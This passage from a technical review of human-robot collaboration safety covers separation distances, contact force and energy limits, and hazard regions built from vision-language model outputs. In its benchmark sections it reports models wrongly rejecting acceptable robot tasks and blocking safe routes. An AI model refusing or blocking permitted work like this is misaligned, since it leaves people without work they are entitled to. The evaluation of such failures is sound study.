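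DGUV also adds the size of the smallest detectable object and, in its example, 50 mm for position uncertainty. In the example cell, this would raise the allowances from 20 cm to 49 cm or 97 cm, and the distance at full speed from 1.09 m to 1.38 m or 1.86 m. The 1.09 m distance is therefore realistic only if the sensor tracks hands. A better sensor may save more space than better brakes, because even an arm that stopped instantly would save only 63 cm.

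### Fixed zones, moving zones and reachable sets

A fixed zone needs the simplest sensing, because a laser scanner near the floor or a camera overhead only has to detect that someone has entered a marked-off area. The integrator usually makes the area large enough for the worst case, with the arm at full speed and as close to the person as it can get. A fixed zone often has an outer warning field too.

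Overhead cameras cannot see beneath an object that someone holds over the zone. DGUV therefore extends the zone upwards in a cone to the camera, so that anything entering the cone also stops the robot. DGUV also warns that someone could get in underneath undetected if the zone starts more than 200 mm above the floor.

The best size for a fixed zone depends on how people move around the robot. Bajrami and colleagues explain that a larger zone lets the robot move faster but makes it stop more often, because it must stop whenever somebody cuts through the zone. They mounted a camera in two working factory cells and recorded people's movements over several shifts. Software then used the recordings to count the stops that each permissible zone size would have caused, and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to lower speed. In one cell, the software's recommended protective distance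 was 1.435 m, down from 1.744 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

The camera only supplied a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed before anything changed, so a tracking error could not make the cell unsafe. Bajrami and colleagues could not publish the full data because of confidentiality agreements, and they found no customers beyond the two companies. The participating companies were also reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

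A moving zone follows the person, the robot or both. It needs a sensor that measures where people are many times a second and is reliable enough for a safety function. Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people have begun to reach the market since a technical specification for them was published in 2022. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere and recalculates the sphere's radius from the separation formula every 0.1 s. The spheres grow when the arm speeds up and shrink when it slows down. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions.

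Parma and colleagues measured a far larger performance loss. They ran a simulated arm for 15,000 seconds next to recorded human movements, using the classical formula to set its speed. On average the arm moved at 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps of its task. A controller that could also steer around the person finished 994 laps, but it strayed from the planned path.

The large difference between the two results seems to come mainly from how often a person was near the arm. The choice of baseline also matters. Bajrami and colleagues cite a method by Scalera and colleagues that adjusts the zones while the robot moves. This method cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones, but only by up to 26.5% compared with another moving-zone method.

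A *reachable set* is the set of all positions that a body part could occupy within a given time. The software starts from the measured position of the hand, for example, and assumes that it can move in any direction at up to a maximum speed. It also calculates the positions the robot would occupy along its actual path while braking. If the two sets never overlap before the robot stops, contact is impossible as long as the assumptions hold.

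This method improves on a single distance by accounting for direction. Suppose the arm in the example cell is moving straight away from the worker's hand at 1.0 m/s. In the 0.4 s before the arm stops, her hand can travel 64 cm toward it, but the arm moves 25 cm further away. With the 20 cm of allowances, the required gap is 59 cm instead of 109 cm. But the system has to know the position of every body part, with a known limit on the error and delay.

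*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on the same data. The team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, in the workspace of a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the arm would have completed under each method.

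| Method | What the sensors must supply | Contact with a moving arm allowed? | Motion completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when any body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | Presence in a fixed area | No | 6.8% |
| Stay at 0.25 m/s all the time | Nothing | Yes | 38.5% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when any body part is within 0.73 m of the base | Presence in a fixed area | Yes | 64.5% |
| Use reachable sets and stop before any contact | Position of every body part, with known error and delay | No | 59.2% |

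Among the methods that rule out contact, better sensing increased completed motion almost ninefold. On a real arm, with people who could see it moving, the method with reachable sets achieved 55.9%, close to the simulated result.

However, these people were inside the arm's workspace nearly all the time, which is the worst case for a fixed zone. If a colleague crosses the zone ten times an hour and each stop lasts 5 s, the robot loses only 1.4% of its time, and a fixed zone may be the better choice because it is cheaper and much easier to verify. In the example cell, a fixed zone would suit the walkway but not the bench, where the worker would keep the arm stopped most of the day.

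### Limits on force, pressure and energy

Where a context allows contact, the permitted distance is zero, so the hazardous region depends mainly on speed. Integrators use three kinds of limit. *Force* is the total push on the body. *Pressure* is the force divided by the contact area, so 100 N through a 10 cm² pad gives 10 N/cm², and the same force through an edge of 0.1 cm² gives 1,000 N/cm². *Kinetic energy* is ½mv², where *m* is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact. Software can calculate kinetic energy before contact, which makes it convenient for controlling an arm.

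Thumm and colleagues give the standard's formula for converting an energy E into a peak force, F = √(2KE), where K is the stiffness of the body part. For example, for a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, an energy of 0.49 J corresponds to a force of about 270 N.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex M of the new standard contains limits for 29 regions of the body. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, which took them from pain thresholds. The annex is informative, so it is not itself binding, but the main text refers to it, and Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential for setting up the safety functions. The standard also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face and head.

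The limits differ for brief and sustained contact. Thumm and colleagues divide a contact into two phases. The force peaks during the first half second, and that peak must be low enough to avoid injury. After that, any force still pressing on the body must stay below the level at which pain begins.

A robot that stops when it detects contact mainly reduces the sustained force. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which such reactions came too late to reduce the initial peak by much. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

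### Clamped and free contact

In a *clamped* or *constrained* contact, the body part is trapped between the robot and something else and cannot move away. In a *free* or *unconstrained* contact, the robot pushes the body part aside. If the gripper in the example cell comes down on a hand resting on the bench, it clamps the hand. If it hits the hand in mid-air at the same speed, the hand recoils and the sustained force hardly matters. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard uses *quasi-static contact* for clamping and *transient contact* for an impact from which the body part can recoil.

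The difference in injuries between clamped and free contact can be large. Thumm and colleagues cite two laboratory studies with sharp and edged tools. In the first, on clamped contact, Kirschner and colleagues found that the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage. In a follow-up study of free contact, critical skin injuries began only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than in the clamped case.

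Thumm and colleagues derived their own energy limits from these studies and, for blunt tools, from the final draft of the standard. The table below shows the limits for blunt tools and for an edge. The speeds in brackets are calculated for a hypothetical arm with an effective mass of 4 kg at the point of contact.

| Body part | Blunt tool, clamped or free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
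| Hand | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J (0.81 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J (0.87 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.32 m/s) |
| Chest | 1.6 J (0.89 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.32 m/s) |
| Face | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) |

The arm could thus move about four times as fast near a free hand as near one it could trap against the bench. This factor of four is more cautious than the factor of 5 to 20 in the injury study. Blunt tools have the same limit for free and trapped hands because Thumm and colleagues apply the standard's values, which come from clamped contact, to free contact as well. The blunt limits are also meant to prevent pain, while the limits for free contact with an edge are meant to prevent skin injury.

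For the sharp-tool limits, Thumm and colleagues also assume that human skin is similar to the skin of dewclaws, the small raised toes on some animals' legs. The assumption is understandable, as nobody can test sharp tools on volunteers, but the limits should include a safety margin to account for it.

To use the higher limits, the software has to rule out clamping. Thumm and colleagues check two conditions for each surface near the arm. A body part can be trapped only if the gap between robot and surface is smaller than the body part's thickness and some point on the robot is moving towards the surface. They take the thickness from the 95th percentile of body measurements to cover nearly everyone, and add thicknesses together if two body parts, such as both hands, could be caught at once.

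A gripper moving level 30 cm above the bench cannot clamp a hand against it, but one descending to 3 cm can. The same speed can therefore be acceptable in one case and unacceptable in the other, even with the same tool and hand. The software also needs a map of every solid surface nearby, because a new box on the bench can turn a free contact into a clamped one.

Thumm and colleagues apply these energy limits in a safety filter that slows the arm whenever a possible contact would exceed them. In the simulation with the six people, allowing contact within the limits raised the completed motion from 59.2% to 82.3%, even when the software treated every contact as clamped. Distinguishing clamped from free contact raised it to 92.6%.

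Thumm and colleagues also tested the limits physically. The arm clamped a certified force gauge using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and none of the measured forces exceeded the limit. To test free contact, the arm struck a pendulum weighted to between about 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the pendulum never received more than the permitted energy. In the force tests, however, they entered the position of the body part manually, so those tests did not show whether a camera would have found a real hand in time.

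Like many methods for limiting contact, this one also assumes that nobody moves into the robot in a way that makes the impact worse. That assumption is weak when people are in a hurry. If a worker thrusts her hand at 1.6 m/s towards a gripper approaching at 0.4 m/s, they meet at a relative speed of 2.0 m/s. For the same masses, that impact has 25 times the energy of the gripper hitting a hand at rest.

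### Two disputed simplifications

Thumm and colleagues criticise two shortcuts in the final draft of the standard. The first is estimating the robot's effective mass in a collision as half its total mass. The actual value, called the *reflected mass*, depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, because the joints give way more easily in some directions than in others. Thumm and colleagues cite work by Kirschner and colleagues showing that the estimate is incorrect and that integrators should use the reflected mass. For a 20 kg arm, the estimate is 10 kg in every posture. If the reflected mass in some posture is 14 kg, the impact has 40% more energy than calculated.

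The other shortcut is the reduced-speed mode. As Thumm and colleagues describe it, any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe under the draft. They object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed and that sharp tools can injure people even on a light robot. The energy limits in the table support the objection. At 0.25 m/s, the 4 kg arm carries 0.125 J, slightly above the limit for the face and six times the limit for an edge that clamps any part of the body. Contact between a blunt tool and a hand at the same speed would be within the limit for any arm that brings less than about 15.7 kg to the contact.

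Hartmann and colleagues report that the published standard requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures of contacts rather than rely on these shortcuts alone, and Annex N describes the instruments and procedure, including worst-case scenarios. If the mass estimate is wrong, the measurement should reveal the error, provided the integrator measures in the right place.

Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical measuring points from experience. But a learned controller's path does not repeat, so the robot may strike a hand at a point, in a posture and from a direction that nobody measured. The integrator would then have to measure the worst combination that the enforced limits still allow, and would need to use the reflected mass to calculate which combination that is.

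None of these limits makes the knife in the example cell safe to touch. Thumm and colleagues note that no ISO standard specifies force limits for sharp contacts, and the limits for an edge come from test tools rather than a utility blade. The knife therefore still needs separation or a stop, which the monitor can apply only if it can recognise that the gripper is holding a knife.

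## Finding hazardous regions that depend on what objects are

The separation formula gives the same distance whether the gripper holds a metal part or a full cup of coffee. That is usually fine for protecting a person from the moving arm. But suppose the arm carries coffee past a laptop left on the bench in the example cell. A cup 20 cm above the laptop and a cup 20 cm to one side are equally far away, yet only the cup above is likely to spill onto the keyboard. The arm could carry a dry sponge along either path without this risk.

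A distance rule can prevent the spill, but only by closing much of the bench to the cup. If the cup travels up to 60 cm above the laptop, the rule has to keep it 60 cm away in every direction. For a 35 cm by 25 cm laptop, this closes about 1.9 m² of bench, while a column above the laptop with a 5 cm margin closes about 0.16 m². But software can define the column only if it has the information that the cup holds liquid, that liquid ruins laptops, and that the danger is above the laptop.

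### Physical and semantic safety

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. *Physical safety* means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls or excessive forces. Engineers can define this set mathematically and have decades of methods for staying out of it. *Semantic safety* means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should not leave a blanket on a space heater or hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and it cannot recognize the second danger from the blueberry's position.

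Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum between the two, according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to follow. The knife in the example cell is fairly close to the physical end, because a blade cuts on contact and the monitor needs only one extra fact, that the gripper is holding a knife. The blanket is much further from that end, since the heater may be off and a fire may take an hour to start.

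Some researchers consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint for a robot that does any job in any building. They have therefore tried to obtain the constraints from language models, which have learned much common sense from text. It is then difficult to turn a phrase such as "not above the laptop" into a region that a safety filter can enforce.

### From a list of objects to shapes

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built an early system of this kind for a robot arm. They first recorded 50 to 200 images of the scene with a depth camera, which measures each point's colour and distance. Software then divided the images into objects and gave each object a name and a cloud of 3D points.

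A large language model, GPT-4o, then receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper, and the name of one object on the map. It supplies three kinds of constraint:

- **Forbidden relations.** A cup of water must not be above the laptop. The system has 12 such relations, including "under" and "around".
- **Caution.** The arm should approach the laptop more slowly while it holds the cup.
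- **Fixed orientation.** The arm should not tilt the cup.

Each forbidden relation becomes a *superquadric*, a smooth closed shape that can range from an ellipsoid to a rounded box. For an ellipsoid, a point at (x, y, z) from the centre has the value

g = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)²,

where a, b and c are half the shape's length, width and height. The point is inside the hazardous region if g is less than 1. For "above", the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits the shape around both sets of points. The result is the column.

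Caution leaves the shape unchanged but lowers the limit on how fast the gripper may approach it. The quantity h = g − 1 falls to zero at the boundary, and Brunke and colleagues let it decrease at a rate of up to h² normally and h²/4 with caution. The filter penalizes departures from the fixed orientation rather than forbidding them, because a strict limit could leave the arm with no permitted motion. The arm may therefore still tilt the cup to satisfy the other constraints.

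Brunke and colleagues tested the language model on more than 50 constraints that they had written themselves. When it had to produce all the constraints at once, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of its output was correct. Asking it one question per pair of objects raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At those rates, in a scene with 100 genuine constraints, the model would find 99 of them and add 66 unnecessary ones. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on the validation data.

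An experiment on the real arm compared the semantic filter with a filter that used only geometry. A person steered the arm by remote control, and the table shows the share of time steps in which the arm broke a constraint.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Geometry only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
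| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

Brunke and colleagues counted violations only against the constraints that the system itself had generated, so the zeros in the table don't rule out hazards that the language model overlooked. The experiment shows that the filter keeps the gripper out of the shapes, but not that the shapes are correct.

In a kitchen, the filter also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup into a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. When volunteers steered the arm to move bottles, they completed 132 moves an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

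The static map is the main obstacle to using this method beside a person. If a worker moves her hand after the camera has recorded the scene, the hazardous region stays where the hand was. The semantic constraints also apply only to a single point at the end of the arm, so the tip of a blade could be inside a region while that point is still outside. The experiment tested the knife near balloons, which do not reach for it as a person might.

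### Inferring rules while the robot moves

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots that enter unfamiliar buildings without a map. As the robot drives, a vision-language model infers the safety rules for each scene directly from the camera image. The designer supplies only general instructions, such as how to recognise signs of danger.

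The model outputs *predicates*, each of which combines a type of object with one of four spatial operators.

| Predicate | Part of the image it selects | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | The floor | A surface meant for travel |
| NEAR(desk) | The desk itself | An object the robot could hit |
| AROUND(wet_floor_sign) | The sign and a border around it | An object whose surroundings are dangerous, or a person |
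| BETWEEN(cone) | The area enclosed by the cones | A closed-off area |

A second network finds the named objects in the image. The software takes all the pixels the model considers safe and removes those it considers unsafe. Next, it uses depth measurements to project the pixels onto a floor map with cells 20 cm wide. Each cell keeps a count of safe and unsafe points, and the estimated probability that it is safe is

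P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe).

A cell with 12 safe points and 8 unsafe ones scores 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the robot may enter it. A safety filter then keeps the robot inside the safe cells.

AROUND adds a border using a fixed setting of 50 pixels, so the border's real width varies with distance from the camera. If this setting widens the object by 25 pixels on each side, then for the camera on the real robot, whose focal length is 552 pixels, the border is about 14 cm wide at 3 m and 32 cm at 7 m. Neither the robot's braking distance nor a person's walking speed affects the width. This hardly matters for a wet floor sign, but around a person the border is much narrower than the separation distances that apply to an arm at full speed.

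Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, with five runs each. In half the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller headed for something unsafe, such as a gap in a line of cones, and the filter had to prevent it. In the other half, the route was harmless and the filter had to let the robot follow it.

| Method | All 60 runs | 30 safe runs | 30 unsafe runs |
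|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules fixed in advance by a language model that never saw the site | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometry only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

The 50.0% for geometry follows from the test's design, because a filter that only avoids obstacles passes every harmless run and fails all the others. The top row is more useful to an integrator. Rules fixed in advance did badly when a language model guessed them without seeing the building, but slightly better than CORE when they were correct. Someone who has assessed a factory cell can supply correct rules, so CORE's advantage is mainly in places that nobody has assessed.

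On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs, compared with 50.0% for the geometry-only method. In one failed run, the model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. In the others, the system missed an object or put the constraint in the wrong place. In one simulated failure, the model listed a trash can and a table but missed the wet floor sign beside them, although the sign was plainly visible in the image.

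Accuracy and speed depended heavily on the model and prompt. On 100 test images, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 identified 91% of the safe predicates and 85% of the unsafe ones, in 4.1 s per image. Qwen3-VL 30B took 26.6 s and scored lower on both. When Ravichandran and colleagues prompted Gemma to skip its written justification, the time fell to 2.8 s, but its scores dropped to 61% and 77%.

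CORE offers little direct evidence about a person at the bench. Only one of the simulated tasks, with five of the 60 runs, involved a person, whom the robot had to avoid approaching in a hospital. CORE also discards depth measurements closer than 3 m, because nearby obstacles block the camera's view of the scene. At a bench, that would remove nearly everything, including the worker.

### CORE's 90% certificate

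Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe region. They model the danger from unsafe regions that the vision-language model has not yet detected. Each new image is another chance to detect such a region, so the guarantee depends on how many images the system can process before the robot reaches it.

They assume the worst case, in which the robot drives straight at an unnoticed region 4 m away at its top speed of 0.35 m/s. The model takes about 3 s per answer, so the robot travels 1.05 m between answers and the model has three chances to identify the region before the robot reaches it. The model found 85% of the unsafe predicates in the image test, but they lower this to 75% because the result from a sample of that size could have been high by chance. If the three chances are independent, the probability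 of missing the region every time is 0.25³, or 1.6%.

The certificate claims less than this because it covers the whole journey, and because noticing a region at the last moment leaves the robot in a worse position than noticing it early. It uses the quantity

c / (r + ℓ),

where r is the distance in metres to the nearest unnoticed region. A computer search gave the constants c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1. The quantity is 0.24 at 4 m and reaches 10 when the robot arrives. According to a theorem called Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten. Keeping the expected value at or below 1 therefore limits the chance of reaching 10, and so of entering an unnoticed region, to 10%.

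The assumption that the model has the same 75% chance in every context is doubtful. A model that overlooks a sign in one image may well overlook it in the next, for the same reason. The theory allows for this by reserving part of the permitted risk for contexts in which the model fails. The paper's main text reserves one third, but the appendix that calculates the certificate reserves none, which it describes as not conservative. If the model always failed in a quarter of contexts and always worked in the rest, the certificate would fall to 75%.

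The assumed delay is also too short. The model took 4.37 s on average in the running system, and placing its answers on the map took another 0.75 s. The robot covers 1.8 m in that time, which leaves two chances instead of three and raises the probability of missing both to 6.3%. The calculation also includes only the robot's movement, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the 4 m before the model answers once.

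Ravichandran and colleagues cite the 93.3% success rate in the unsafe simulated runs as confirmation. But that is 28 of 30 runs, and a system with a true success rate of 85% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. The real robot succeeded in 86.6% of unsafe tasks, slightly below the certified rate, though this was based on only 15 runs. The certificate is perhaps most useful for choosing a speed limit, since it links the robot's speed to the model's delay and error rate.

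### Rejecting a task or reshaping its path

CORE marks places where the robot itself should not go, but for an arm, the hazard often depends on what the gripper is carrying. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) object that CORE produces the same regions whatever the robot is doing. Their system gives the vision-language model the instruction as well as the image.

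The model first accepts or rejects the task. It should refuse to heat a metal cup in a microwave, for example, because no path makes that safe. *HazardArena* (2026) gives a reason to put this check outside the learned controller. In that study, a policy trained only on safe tasks completed matching hazardous ones on a real arm in 39.6% of attempts on average, close to its 46.0% on the safe versions. The policy learned to refuse only after additional training on refusals, which cut the hazardous completions to 0.4%.

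If the model accepts the task, it outputs pairs of objects and the relation to avoid. For "move the cup of coffee next to the laptop", it outputs the cup, the laptop, "spill hazard" and "avoid above". The model must answer by calling one of a fixed set of functions, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues call a toolset, so the answer is always in a form the software can process.

To build the region, the software locates the laptop in the image, converts its pixels to 3D points, and extends them upwards into a pillar. It counts the points in small cubes and smooths the counts into a density ρ. The value of the *risk field* at a position x is

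Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ.

Here ρ_ref is the density at the surface of the region, and κ controls how far the field extends. Γ is 1 on the surface, higher outside and lower inside. With κ = 1, Γ is 1.69 where the density is half that at the surface, and 0.31 where it is twice that. The software evaluates the field at the corners, face centres and centre of a box around the cup, takes the lowest value, and steers the arm around the region. It uses several points because a single point at the end of the arm would not account for the size of the held object.

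Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven models, each with an ordinary prompt and with the toolset. The F1 score combines the share of reported hazards that are real with the share of real hazards that the model reports, and 100 is perfect. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the ordinary prompt, then the figure for the toolset.

| Model | F1 score | Missed hazards (%) | Acceptable tasks rejected (%) |
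|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 → 86.2 | 25.0 → 7.5 | 79.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.2 → 38.1 | 73.9 → 60.3 | 25.6 → 9.3 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 91.1 → 73.8 | 13.2 → 41.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.6 → 77.3 | 27.0 → 23.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 → 86.6 | 0.7 → 23.6 | 10.9 → 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 93.4 → 96.2 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6 → 89.5 | 6.3 → 10.8 | 0.0 → 1.6 |

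The toolset raised the F1 score of five models and lowered it for Gemini ER 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, missed more hazards with the toolset, even though F1 rose for those two. Missed hazards matter more for safety than F1 does, because a missed hazard gets no region, whereas an unnecessary region causes a detour. Perhaps some models describe hazards well in free text but do worse when they have to choose from a short list of functions.

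Sosa Guzmán and colleagues write that a stronger model can replace GPT-4o without changes to the rest of the system. That is true of the software, but the results for the two Gemini models suggest that an integrator should repeat the hazard test after every replacement.

The robot experiments used GPT-4o because GPT-6 cost more than four times as much. The simulations included three tasks with an avoidable hazard and three harmless variants, such as moving a toy cube instead of a cup. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm finished the task without entering a hazardous region. The last two columns are averages of the individual task results.

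| Method | Cup near laptop | Drawer near plant | Dripping steak | Average, three hazards | Average, three harmless variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Model sees the instruction only | 46.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.6% | 75.6% |
| Model reads a text description of the scene | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 66.8% |
| Model sees the image, with toolset | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.6% | 65.9% | 97.0% |

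The improvement is large, but the full system still failed in about a third of the hazardous runs. The paper's overall figure of 81.4% is higher because it includes the harmless variants.

In the rejection test, every version of the system refused all 96 runs of tasks it should refuse. A system that refused everything would do equally well, so the false refusals are more informative. With an image but no toolset, the model wrongly refused 78 of 93 runs with an avoidable hazard. With a text description and the toolset, it refused 24. With both the image and the toolset, it refused none and accepted all 90 harmless runs.

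On a real arm, the system completed nine of ten runs safely, compared with two of ten for obstacle avoidance. It also refused to put a fork in a toaster all five times. The tests used tabletop objects with no people present, and the system took a single image before the arm started. The results suggest that a model can identify which objects are dangerous together, but they do not show that the hazardous region would follow the moving hand of a person at the bench.

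### Naming a hazard and judging a contact

Vision-language models are considerably worse at detecting when a robot is about to hit someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested three of them on short clips of a mobile robot and a person in simulated homes. The models had to classify each clip as safe, a collision with the surroundings, or a collision with the person. In a second task, they had to warn of imminent collisions.

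The best score on either task was 56% (the average F1 score across the three classes), while a human expert reached 74% on the same kind of clips. Across the models and camera settings, accuracy on clips showing a collision with the person averaged only 39%. The models were also prone to false alarms. With ordinary colour images from the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 gave a warning in 77.3% of the near misses, where nothing was about to collide. Depth images did not reliably help, apparently because the models could not convert them into a distance from the robot's body.

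In the three region-building systems, the language model names the objects and the relation, and ordinary geometry determines the positions. Wang and colleagues tested models that had to do both, and the results favour dividing the work. However, newer models may do better, and an arm fixed to a bench is a simpler case than a robot walking through a house.

None of the three systems learns how much distance people consider appropriate for a particular object. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, estimate this from videos of a person moving objects safely around other objects. They calculate a safety score for two objects at distance d as

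v = P(distance below d | safe, pair) × P(safe | pair).

The first factor comes from the videos and the second from a language model. In an invented example, people handling a knife safely keep it within 30 cm of someone 10% of the time, and the language model rates the pair's general safety at 0.3. The score at 30 cm is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In the same example, a sponge with factors of 0.6 and 0.95 scores 0.57. The method needs no recordings of dangerous behaviour, which is an advantage when the danger is a knife near a person. But Chen and colleagues stress that the score has no absolute physical meaning, only an order. The scores can rank the knife as more hazardous than the sponge, but an integrator cannot use them as stopping distances.

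### The knife in the example cell

Of the three region-building methods, Brunke and colleagues' probably suits the knife best because it covers position, speed and orientation. Suppose the arm in the example cell is carrying the utility knife at 0.5 m/s while the colleague comes down the walkway. The software queries the language model about each object and person in turn. Plausible answers are "around", "above" and "caution" for both the colleague and the worker, nothing for the metal parts, and a fixed orientation for the knife.

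These answers contain no distances, so the integrator has to add them. The separation formula requires 69 cm at this speed, and if the blade extends 15 cm beyond the gripper, the total is 84 cm. If the software represents the colleague as an upright cylinder with a radius of 30 cm, the hazardous region is a cylinder with a radius of 1.14 m, extended upwards to cover "above". For a gripper 0.9 m from her along the bench and 0.5 m across it,

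g = (0.9/1.14)² + (0.5/1.14)² = 0.82.

Because g is below 1, the gripper is inside the region. At 0.25 m/s, the radius shrinks to 0.96 m and g rises to 1.14, so the same position is acceptable. The cylinder has to move with the colleague, so her position must come from the sensor used for separation monitoring, not from a map recorded earlier.

The fixed orientation needs more care because this method uses the orientation the gripper had when it picked the object up. If the arm takes the knife by the handle, the filter will keep the blade pointing away from the gripper, and therefore towards the worker at the handover. To avoid this, the arm must leave the handle free when it grasps the knife.

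When a robot hands someone an object, *Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to identify the part the person will need to hold, and the arm grasps the object elsewhere. In a study with 30 participants, this increased trust in the robot, and keeping the gripper away from the receiving hand made people feel safer. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) generates images of hands using the object and matches them to the person's actual hand as it approaches. For one type of utility knife, though, an integrator could simply design a rack that presents the knife the right way round.

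The same goes for recognising the knife. The example cell has only three possible loads, and a sensor in the knife's slot can detect when the arm has taken it. The integrator could run the language model once, during the risk assessment, and have an engineer delete the unnecessary constraints. Finding 99% of the constraints along with many false ones is a good result for that purpose, because deleting a constraint is easier than thinking of a missing one. A model that watches the bench during production could still add restrictions, for instance if someone has left a scraper among the parts. If it could never remove any, its false alarms would only waste time.

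The region around the worker rules out a handover, as any minimum distance would. It shrinks as the arm slows, but the separation formula never gives less than 36 cm, so the rule also has to specify when the region stops applying and what limit replaces it.

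## Writing a rule with its condition, its limit and its release

A programmer could not implement "Keep the blade away from people" without asking when the rule starts, when it ends, and what the arm should do if the camera fails. An integrator has to settle five points for each rule. The table shows them for a simple rule in the example cell, with invented numbers.

| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
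| Condition | A person is within 1.0 m of the gripper |
| Limit | The gripper moves at no more than 0.25 m/s |
| Release | Nobody has been within 1.2 m for a full second |
| Priority | Any rule that requires a stop comes first |
| Default | If no valid distance has arrived for 0.1 s, the software assumes a distance of zero |

The release is not simply the opposite of the condition. Measured distances always fluctuate a little, so if the limit also ended at 1.0 m, a person standing there could make the arm speed up and slow down several times a second. The larger distance also exceeds the 1.09 m that the separation formula requires at full speed. (The 1.0 m in the condition is a round number that keeps the arithmetic below simple. It falls short of 1.09 m, and even at 0.25 m/s the arm needs a gap of 51 cm, so the cell would still need the separation rule.)

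When the software no longer knows a variable's value, it should assume the value that leads to the stricter limit. If it doesn't know what the gripper is holding, it should assume the knife. If it doesn't know whether a handover is in progress, it should assume that none is, because a handover permits contact.

### Four hazards in a welding cell

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, worked out such rules for a real cell at a UK company. A fixed arm takes a workpiece from a bench, carries it to a spot welder and brings it back, while an operator uses the same bench. The company's own safety analysis had led to a range finder near the welder and a light barrier across the bench, each of which triggered an emergency stop. They wanted a safety controller that would respond more mildly and could also restart the work.

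They identified four situations in which there is still time to prevent an accident and called them latent causes. The letters in the codes stand for human, robot, workbench, safeguarded area and close.

| Code | Situation | Response | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRW | Operator and robot use the bench at the same time | Monitored stop | The operator has left the bench |
| HW | Operator comes to the bench while the robot is away from it | Power and force limiting if the robot brings a workpiece to the bench | The operator has left the bench |
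| HS | Operator is in the safeguarded area while the robot is moving or the welder is on | Welder off, robot in speed and separation monitoring | The operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
| HC | Operator is close to the welding spot while robot and welder are working | Welder off, robot in monitored stop | The operator has left, and a reset procedure follows |

The releases become more demanding as the danger grows. At the bench, the operator only has to step away, but after HC the cell needs a reset before it can resume.

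### From a hazard to a risk factor

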